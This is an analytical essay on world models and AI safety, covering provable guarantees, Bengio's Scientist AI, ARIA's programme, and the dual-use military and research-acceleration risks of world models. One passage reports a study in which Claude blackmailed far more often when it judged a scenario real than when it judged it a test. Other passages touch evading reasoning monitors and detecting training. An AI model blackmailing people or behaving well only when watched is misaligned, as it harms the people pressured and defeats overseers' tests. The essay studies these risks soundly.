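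The verifier may refuse a safe action because it ran out of time or because the world model is too vague to support a proof. The system therefore needs a fallback that someone has already shown to be safe. On a power grid, the fallback can't simply be to do nothing, because inaction can also cause a blackout.

A controller that acts many times a second can't wait for a new proof each time, so engineers prove something about the controller before they switch it on. Suppose that every second it halves any deviation from the target frequency, and that outside disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz:

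|next deviation| ≤ 0.5 × |deviation| + 0.1

If the deviation is at most 0.2 hertz now, it will be at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 hertz a second later, and the same holds for every second after that. This calculation covers every possible sequence of disturbances, which no number of test runs could do.

The 0.2-hertz limit is a simple example of a *certificate*, a mathematical object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find. A real grid has far too many variables for anyone to find a certificate by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training neural networks to find certificates and using a small, trusted program to check them. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof.

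But the proof relies on the figure of 0.1 hertz. If a disturbance of 0.3 hertz is possible, the deviation can reach 0.4 hertz, and the certificate is correct only for the modeled grid, not the real one.

### How much the model's errors add

A simple calculation shows how far a guarantee depends on its world model. Let ε be the verified chance of harm over T steps. Let η be the model's largest error in any single step, measured in *total variation*, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to the same event. Then

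real chance of harm ≤ ε + Tη

To see why, we can imagine running the model and reality side by side from the same starting state, with their chance events matched as closely as possible. At each step they diverge with a probability of at most η, so the chance that they diverge at some point in T steps is at most Tη. If they never diverge, harm happens in reality only when it happens in the model, and the chance of harm in the model is at most ε. The chance of harm in reality is therefore at most ε + Tη.

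With T = 1,000 and η = one in a million, the model's errors add up to 0.001. If the verifier has proved that ε is one in a million, the real chance of harm could still be about one in a thousand. Proving a smaller ε would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the model's errors. For a policy that is certain to be safe in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues use the equivalent of the p^k formula with p = 1 − η, which gives at least a 99.9% chance of safety here.

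| Largest error per step (η) | Added risk over 1,000 steps | Added risk over 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| One in a million | 0.001 | No guarantee |
| One in a billion | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in under two minutes and about 315 million in a year. Keeping the added risk to 0.001 over that year would require an η of about three in a trillion.

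The formula gives the worst case, and many errors are harmless or make the model too pessimistic. But η has to hold in every situation the AI can reach, including any it finds by revising its proposal until one version passes.

Most of the world models covered so far would be a poor basis for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Trained black-box simulators, which would include Dreamer's model and Genie, are at level 1. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The audit matters because a program can pass its tests and still lack a rule. Level 4 requires a proof that the world model correctly simplifies the laws of physics.

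### People, institutions and biology

A very small η is hard to establish by experiment. Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below one in a million requires about three million independent trials in which the event never happens. Engineers can run that many trials on an electronic switch, but they cannot repeat a bank run or an election that often.

People also react to the system that the model is supposed to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which would make earlier safety figures too optimistic. Physicists know the laws relevant to biology well, but whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of a person's cells, which nobody can deduce from those laws.

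One solution is for the world model to list everything a person might do, without estimating how likely each action is. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe in every case. If the list is complete, mistakes about what people are likely to do do not add to the risk.

The drawback is extreme caution. Suppose a pedestrian on the kerb could be in front of a car within half a second. To be safe whatever the pedestrian does, the car must be able either to stop in time or to get past first. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car can go no faster than about 25 kilometres an hour beside every such pedestrian, even if it reacts instantly. A list of everything a government or a financial market might do would be so broad that the verifier could prove almost nothing.

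Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the open world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Every approach to AI safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. These are good reasons to build such models, but they don't show that the guarantees would be strong enough to use.

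Proponents of checking actions against a world model also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument is less convincing, because the AI only has to predict how its own plan will unfold, while a verifier has to rule out every way the plan could cause harm.

### Writing down what counts as harm

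Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still have to specify what counts as harm, as they would with LeCun's guardrails. Nobody has a precise definition of "harmful advice" for a chatbot, for example. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but if it is a bad one, proving that the system satisfies it doesn't rule out harm. A verifier could prove that the knife robot's arm never swings fast while the person detector's score is above 0.5, and the robot could still cut someone kneeling if the detector scored them below that.

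Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. It can also be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than that of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. Some useful specifications are narrow enough to write today, such as the requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens.

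### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has a plan for when nobody can write down a single trustworthy model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. One intended use is to estimate the risk of an action that another AI proposes, and to block the action if the risk is too high.

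Scientist AI is meant to keep several theories in play and weight each one by how well the evidence supports it:

chance of harm = Σ (probability of the theory × chance of harm if the theory is true)

Suppose an AI agent wants to add a new cleaning chemical to a building's water pipes:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical breaks down harmlessly | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
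| It irritates some people's skin | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| It reacts with the pipes and releases a poison | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The total risk is about 0.6%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would put it at 0.01%, sixty times lower. If the limit were 0.1%, Scientist AI would block the action even though it rated the chemical as probably harmless. But the average will also miss the danger if none of the theories includes the poison.

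Bengio wants the predictor to have no goals because a guardrail with goals might misreport a risk to achieve them. He launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. In July 2026 its researchers published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a mathematical safety case that depends on two features of the predictor's training.

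First, the training data separate facts from claims. If a manufacturer's website says a chemical is safe, the predictor learns that the manufacturer made this claim. Whether the chemical is safe is a separate, hidden fact whose probability the predictor has to estimate. The manufacturer may have made the claim because it wants to sell the product. This should teach the predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

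The second is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If a forecast of a bank's collapse makes customers withdraw their money, the collapse can't improve the forecast's score during that training run. The predictor can still forecast how people would react to its answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing one reaction rather than another.

Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system goes ahead with the odds if it holds back. If the ratio is above a threshold, the guardrail gives no prediction, and a safe fallback can take over. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. Raising the chance of harm from 0.02% to 0.6% multiplies the odds by about 30, while raising it from 20% to 60% multiplies them by only 6. A guardrail that blocked tenfold increases would stop the first action and allow the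 second, even though the second adds far more risk.

### LawZero's safety case and results so far

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training made them a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

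They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and random errors are rarely coordinated. They also argue that C should be small because training doesn't reward the consequences of predictions, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't provide a measured value for either number. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the case rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

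The theorem also covers only one kind of danger. It excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. A predictor that had seen no evidence of the poisonous reaction would report a low risk, and someone could still die. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the best conclusions that the available data support. Those conclusions may differ from reality, so the problem that η measures remains. They also leave out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They give requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no complete algorithm.

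The safety case is therefore an argument for building Scientist AI rather than evidence that it works. LawZero's publication list also includes a discussion of whether a model could use noise inside its own network to detect that it is in training. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

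LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million to LawZero, which BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

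Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. It has £59 million in backing, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, writes that this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

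The aims have changed considerably since then. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning and moved the money to software tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general AI models to develop many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls physical processes, but the first round continued.

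The updated plan of May 2026 focuses on cybersecurity. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to verify security-critical software or to attack it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

By mid-2026, ARIA's programme had mostly produced foundations for later work. ARIA was still building and testing its open-source toolkit. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified the most promising uses for AI. This is useful preparation, but still far from an AI running a supply chain with a proven limit on harm.

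The programme's history supports the objection that guaranteed safety would arrive too late. ARIA had hypothesised that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but it says AI progress disproved this, so such models were available before the gatekeepers were. Proofs are also expensive, because they require specialists and the work has tended to grow quickly with the size of the system.

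Supporters reply that the same progress makes proofs easier to produce. An AI can do the difficult search, and nobody has to trust the AI because a simple program checks the result. They are probably right about the proofs, but AI helps less with the world model and the specification. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, people mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they still have to check.

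### Power grids and other bounded systems

Guarantees are most realistic where engineers know the equations, can measure the important quantities and have a safe backup. A power grid meets these conditions fairly well. Its specification can be a set of limits on voltage, frequency and the load on each line, without having to define human welfare. The model can treat demand and weather as ranges. ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible application, although its first demonstrations will be in cybersecurity.

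Software is even more self-contained, and the evidence there is better. In a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs covered only the software, so the model did not include those properties.

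### What assurance needs from a world model

Cars and many robots work in places whose limits are harder to define. Engineers who certify them practise *safety assurance*, gathering evidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended setting. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that good prediction isn't enough for this, and that a world model for assurance should also represent its assumptions, its uncertainty, cause and effect, and the conditions under which the system may operate.

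Causes matter because assurance must cover changes that may be missing from the recorded data. Suppose a model learns from recordings in which careful drivers slow down in fog and rarely crash. It may predict that fog is fairly safe, which is accurate for those drivers but dangerously wrong for an autonomous car that keeps its speed. Engineers need to know what happens if visibility falls while everything else stays the same.

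The operating conditions also have to be explicit so that an autonomous car can detect when it has left them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full set of driving rules for normal conditions and a smaller set that a backup system must obey everywhere else. Monitors check whether the assumptions about normal conditions still hold and switch to the backup when those assumptions are about to fail. The backup relies on weaker assumptions, so its guarantee should hold in more situations, even if all it can do is pull over.

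Zou adds that parts of a vehicle's safety case may contradict each other. A perception system, a planner, a test simulator and a runtime monitor can each have their own model of the road. If the simulator gives the camera a range of 120 metres in rain and the real range is 80, the car can pass every simulated test and still brake too late on the road.

Using one shared model for everything would remove such contradictions, but Wang and colleagues warn that when the same network predicts the future, chooses the action and judges the result, one mistake can affect all three. A network that fails to detect a cyclist may plan a path through the cyclist and then approve it. An independent check needs its own sensors or model, and ideally both.

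Road testing can support these arguments but can't replace them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without an intervention suggest a failure rate below one in a million miles, but a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test without a failure about 37% of the time. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure, and a major change to the car's software or to the traffic around it could require repeating the test.

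## Whether world-model research speeds up capability more than safety

An accurate model of the road helps engineers test a self-driving car and build a better one. Similar techniques could guide a drone to a target. To tell which effect matters more, we need a baseline, such as a future in which developers only scale up language models.

Suppose that in this future a dangerous capability arrives in 2033 and reliable ways to control it arrive in 2035, a lag of 24 months. If world-model research makes the capability arrive *a* months earlier and the control methods *s* months earlier, then

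new lag = 24 + a − s

If s = 6, the lag grows to 30 months when a = 12 and shrinks to 20 months when a = 2. Nobody can observe what would happen without world-model research, so any estimate of a and s has to be based on how the research could speed up capability and safety work. If someone else would have done the same work a month later, it adds only a month to a or s.

### Practice environments

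AI agents need environments to train in, and people have had to build most of them by hand. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a test of Google DeepMind's agent SIMA 2. After training on commercial games, the agent could follow instructions and complete tasks in worlds it had never seen, generated by the world model Genie 3. Tran thinks such models could eventually supply unlimited training environments on demand.

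The SIMA 2 test shows that skills from ordinary games carry over to generated worlds, but it doesn't show that practice in generated worlds improves an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives more direct evidence of that, because practice in its simulated offices improved a small agent. But software agents can usually practise in real software, so simulated practice probably saves fewer months of development for them than for robots.

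Developers may also be able to improve world models fairly easily by spending more on data and computing power. According to Tran, the self-driving company Wayve found that its world model improves predictably with both, as language models do. The main limit is the supply of recordings labelled with actions. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), points out that developers can't collect these recordings from the web and have to operate physical machines to get them. This requirement slows newcomers more than companies that already run large fleets.

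### Drones, weapons and industrial sabotage

Both policy papers treat world models as dual-use, meaning the same system has civilian and military uses. Zhang and colleagues expect world models to make drones and robots cheaper and more adaptable, which could give poorer countries and smaller groups military options they now lack. A country with little combat experience could also rehearse its plans in simulation.

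Tran describes three more specific dangers. They differ a great deal in how accurate the model would have to be.

When an enemy jams a drone's GPS signal, the drone can estimate its position from its own motion or by matching its camera view to the terrain, but Tran says both methods are crude. A world model could combine data from the onboard sensors into a fuller picture and use it to steer. This seems the most plausible of the three in the near term, because the drone can correct small errors with each new camera image.

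Tran says the hard part of attacking an industrial system is understanding the machinery well enough to cause a particular physical effect, rather than breaking in. A model trained on data from chemical plants might predict what happens if a certain valve closes. Plant operators want the same prediction, and LeCun has named chemical factories, steel mills and jet engines as systems he would like to model. An attacker would still have to learn how the specific plant is set up.

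Governments test nuclear and hypersonic weapon designs in classified simulators that they have checked against decades of experiments. Tran argues that a general world model could give less capable states credible simulations without those experiments, letting them develop advanced weapons rapidly. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, because a new weapon operates under conditions that few people have recorded, and Kang and colleagues found that video generators were least accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Tran herself says that real tests would still be necessary.

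### Predicting the results of AI experiments

World models could also speed up AI research itself, which would make every other capability arrive sooner. AI agents can now propose more experiments than anyone can run. A *research world model* takes the current training setup as the state and a proposed change as the action, and predicts the result of the experiment.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested language models in this role on more than 2,600 records from nine research environments. The experiments behind these records used over 171,000 GPU-hours, about 65 per record. Giving a model earlier results from the same environment improved its ranking of new experiments by 0.27 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. When agents used the predictions to choose which experiments to run, their best result improved by 15.8% with records from the same environment and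 11.6% with records from other environments. Adding records could help more than switching language models, so a company with a large private archive of experiments may have a lasting advantage.

*MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs. The training data includes failed runs because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where an agent most needs the prediction. The model's agreement with the real output rose from 59.4% to 62.8% when it also had to state the type of error and the program's score separately.

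Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, go a step further and use the predictions to train an AI to have better research ideas. Their system, LM2LM, measures an idea by

gain = loss of the reference model − loss of the changed model

where a lower loss means that the model predicts text better. Measuring this for every idea would be very expensive. By their estimate, ordinary reinforcement learning would require 25,600 training runs, which would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. LM2LM replaces nearly all of these runs with predictions:

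1. The researchers run 100 real experiments and give the results to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which serves as the research world model. Its weights never change.
2. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, proposes changes to the way a language model is built or trained, eight for each situation.
3. GPT-6 Sol predicts the gain from each proposal. The reward is this prediction, adjusted for the scale of the task, with a penalty for repeating an earlier idea and a small bonus for an unusual one.
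4. Reinforcement learning makes the Qwen model more likely to produce proposals with high rewards.
5. At three points in training, GPT-6 Astra writes the code for the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rates highest, and the researchers run them. GPT-6 Sol receives the real results, which brings the total to 200 real experiments.

Lin and colleagues then ran each system's proposals on tasks kept out of training. The table gives the average gain and the share of proposals that made the model worse. Some tasks involve *diffusion* language models, which fill in text in stages instead of generating one token at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models, so the two columns of gains aren't comparable.

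| Source of the proposals | Gain, ordinary models | Made it worse | Gain, diffusion models | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

A small model trained on predicted results therefore proposed better changes, on average, than the large model that made the predictions. Generating its data cost about $40,000, compared with $60,000 for the 300 records, but reinforcement learning brought the total cost of LM2LM to $56,000, so the overall saving was small. The small model also did well on a family of models that Lin and colleagues had excluded from its training, with an average gain of 53.7, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records.

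The averages make LM2LM look more dominant than it was. On ordinary language models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only about 52% of the 60 test situations, so its advantage came from a few large gains rather than consistently better ideas.

The experiment is also a clear case of model exploitation. Without the corrections in step 5, the share of proposal pairs that GPT-6 Sol ranked correctly fell from 72% early in training to 37% by step 128, worse than guessing. The model overrated a harmful change to the training of NanoChat, a small language model, and by step 64 that change made up 79% of the proposals for NanoChat. With the corrections, its share fell to 8%. Exploitation didn't cancel all the benefits, though, as a version with 200 fixed records and no corrections still gained an average of 14.76 after 96 steps.

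It is hard to say how much LM2LM adds to the capability speed-up from world-model research. It improves single proposals rather than whole research projects, and the example Lin and colleagues give of a model it trains has 486 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A change that helps such a model may do nothing for a frontier system. The predictor is also an ordinary language model, so a company that only scaled up language models could use the same method. Much of the speed-up would therefore happen even without separate world models.

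The same method could in principle help safety researchers choose experiments, for instance by predicting which changes to training would make a model less deceptive. But capability research will probably benefit sooner, because a computer can measure a model's loss automatically after every run, and nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to measure deception. Lin and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a measured gain doesn't guarantee that a change is safe, and they call for human oversight and independent evaluation.

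### Safety benefits that also raise capability

The most obvious safety benefit of a world model is that developers and buyers can test a system in it without causing real harm. Zhang and colleagues note that a city buying a self-driving shuttle has to check how the shuttle behaves in rare and dangerous situations, and that simulation is often the only practical way to do so at scale. Cheap tests also shorten development, so the shuttle reaches the road sooner.

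A bad simulator can help a car pass its tests without making anyone safer. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model understates how easily cars skid in rain, a car trained and tested in it can drive too fast and still pass. The most useful simulator often belongs to the seller, who knows the car's sensors and weaknesses, so a city may not be able to tell whether the car is safe or only does well under conditions the seller chose.

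Tran also warns that an agent may behave well only because it recognises a test. In an Anthropic study of 16 language models, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested. Tran suspects that an agent with a good model of reality would be better at telling tests from real situations. The study involved only text, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. If Tran is right, better world models would make some safety tests less informative.

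Rehearsing rare hazards also improves both safety and capability. Wayve generates scenes of emergency braking and of cars suddenly cutting in, and uses them for both training and testing. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that crosses a leak zone in a chemical plant, where turning the wrong valve could be disastrous. A robot that has practised this is safer, but it can also do a job that no robot could do before. An army can use the same kind of rehearsal to prepare an attack.

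Tran also cites a review of driving and robotics models in which cars swerved for no physical reason and objects passed through barriers. No model averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the review's safety criteria. In another experiment, researchers altered the spatial data that a driving model receives. Up to 55% of the attacks produced the intended error, such as a missing vehicle, in video that still looked normal. Training on the corrupted video made route planning about 20% worse. An attacker could therefore make a model hide hazards that it is meant to simulate.

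Uncertainty estimates serve capability as well as safety, because systems often need them to work. The walking robot ANYmal D, for example, needed a strong penalty on uncertain predictions. MOPO penalises uncertain predictions in a similar way. Wang and colleagues list it as a representative defence in their survey of world-model safety, and researchers also use it to earn higher rewards from recorded data. In LM2LM, checking the predictor against real results raised the average gain from 14.76 to 17.06 for the same number of experiments.

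Some measures do more for safety than for capability. A fallback controller or a limit on predicted harm mostly restricts what a system does. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a time-stamped record of what a machine perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. This record would help investigators after an accident without making the machine much more capable.

Nearly all these benefits concern accidents. Better tests and uncertainty estimates make a drone less likely to crash or hit the wrong building, but they don't protect the people its owner wants to attack. Such tests and estimates also do little to slow AI systems that improve other AI systems. World-model research may therefore shorten the lag between capability and safety for accidents with robots and cars, but lengthen it for deliberate misuse and automated AI research. This seems more likely than the same effect on every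 danger.

### Money and effort

Investors have put large sums into world models:

| Company | Amount | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Intuition | $134 million | October 2025 | Completed |
| World Labs | $1 billion | February 2026 | Completed |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | Completed |
| Emulate | Up to $700 million | September 2026 | In talks |

Investors valued Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to CNA's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion*. The deal was Europe's largest seed round (first major funding round), according to PitchBook data cited in Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs* reports that World Labs had raised a total of $1.23 billion by February.

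Three former members of Google DeepMind's world-model team, including Jack Parker-Holder of Genie 3, founded Emulate in August 2026. In September the startup was in talks to raise $700M, but the investors had not agreed terms (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

AMD's deal to buy World Labs values the company at $8.2 billion, up from more than $5 billion in February, according to Bloomberg's *World Labs’ Fei-Fei Li Is Worth $1.6 Billion After AMD Deal* (2026). AMD is paying in stock, which goes to the owners rather than into research. The deal may still speed up the research by giving World Labs access to more computing power. World Labs (2026) said in September that it expected the deal to close by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval.

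The three completed rounds add up to about $2.2 billion. Newcomer's *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic alone had committed to spend $518 billion, about 240 times as much, on cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the coming years. The comparison is rough because it sets money raised against future spending and leaves out what Google DeepMind and NVIDIA spend on their own world models. But it suggests that start-ups devoted to world models are still a small part of the industry.

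Funding counts also depend on what companies call themselves. AMI's Alexandre LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would "call itself a world model to raise funding", according to Financial Express.

On the safety side, LawZero has C$300 million and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million. Comparing these sums with the $2.2 billion would not give a meaningful ratio, because LawZero and ARIA also fund work that has little to do with learned simulators, and the start-ups will spend some of their money on reliability. LeBrun says AMI will develop applications where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", but this doesn't show what share of its budget goes to safety.

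Counting papers doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues' safety survey cites 163 works, but these include Dreamer, MuZero and Genie as background, so the total doesn't measure relative effort. Many of the defence methods also improve performance, as MOPO does, so a count would have to include their papers under both safety and capability.

### What the policy papers recommend

Stanford HAI and the Institute for Security and Technology published their analyses in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues argue that current AI rules deal mainly with what a system produces or may do, while a world model also raises the question of whether the simulated environment is accurate enough for its purpose. They conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical use.

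They want NIST, the US standards institute, to develop shared tests, and they want existing rules to keep requiring rigorous field tests until the shared ones are ready. Safeguards should depend on how someone uses a system rather than on the type of model, because developers can easily get around thresholds based on type. A company using a simulator to certify a robot would face far more requirements than one using a generator for concept art.

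Tran finds a similar gap in US military rules. The Defense Department's manual for testing autonomous systems requires tests under hostile conditions but doesn't address whether the simulated world used to train a system was trustworthy.

Tran, like Zhang and colleagues, also wants the research to go faster. Zhang and colleagues call early leadership in world models an urgent national security priority and propose public collections of robot data. These would let university researchers check companies' claims, but they would also remove one of the main limits on capability. Tran wants the United States and its allies to lead, and says China has a "deliberate, state-backed lead". Her evidence is that a Chinese research roadmap made world models a priority and that China's factories produce a lot of useful data. This is stronger evidence of ambition and a data advantage than of better models.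 Zhang and colleagues are unsure whether such data can make up for less computing power. If governments act on fears of falling behind, they could raise *a* well before any new tests raise *s*.

Fei-Fei Li co-wrote the Stanford brief and was running World Labs when it was published. The brief discloses her role there and HAI's funding from NVIDIA and Google. Public spending on world models would benefit all three companies. But the brief also recommends independent tests that could hurt them, so it doesn't simply argue for their interests.

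### Would language models get there anyway?

Frontier systems have improved very quickly without a separate world model, including at unfamiliar games and robot control. If that continues, world-model research would bring dangerous capability forward only slightly. Angjoo Kanazawa's view that language models already contain a good world model lends this some support, as does an Anthropic employee's prediction that general methods will win in robotics, though neither was discussing the effect on safety.

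LeCun thinks that scaling up language models will not produce general intelligence, and that world models are the missing step. If he is right, an AI industry that only scaled up language models would stall before reaching the most dangerous capabilities, and his own research would remove that obstacle. The stronger the case for his view, the more we should expect world-model research to speed up capability.

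Even a small chance that LeCun is right could account for most of the expected effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that world models are necessary, in which case the research brings dangerous capability forward by five years, and an 80% chance that they aren't, in which case it does so by two months. The expected value of a is then

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 2 = 13.6 months

and 12 of those months come from the less likely case. These numbers are invented, but they show why the recent success of language models doesn't settle the question. The value of s would also be higher if LeCun were right, because people would then have to control systems built on world models, and early safety work on such systems would matter a great deal.

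### Do safety methods for language models carry over?

Tran argues that even if the added acceleration is small, a move to world models could make existing safety work less useful. She points out that government evaluations, red-teaming and model documentation developed mostly around systems whose outputs and reasoning people can read. Nobody can read a JEPA's predictions this way, so some of its faults may become visible only when a robot acts on those predictions.

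Nabla, AMI's healthcare partner, claims nearly the reverse. According to Tran, Nabla expects such systems to reason over an explicit, traceable internal state and leave a clear audit trail for regulators. Both claims could be partly right, because a company can log every latent state even if nobody can tell what the states mean.

Some safety methods would lose more of their usefulness than others. Researchers can train probes on V-JEPA 2's activations much as they do on a language model's, although they would need new labels for physical properties such as whether a person is nearby. They could not monitor the written reasoning of a planner that compares latent states, because it produces none. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that monitoring written reasoning may become less useful even if language models remain dominant.

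If tests before release become less informative, Tran expects regulators to rely more on monitoring, recalls and legal liability afterwards. These work reasonably well for a faulty warehouse robot, which its maker can switch off and repair, but much less well for a weapon or for software that anyone can copy. Tran therefore also suggests runtime monitors that can intervene and limits built into the system's design, neither of which requires predicting the system's behaviour in advance.
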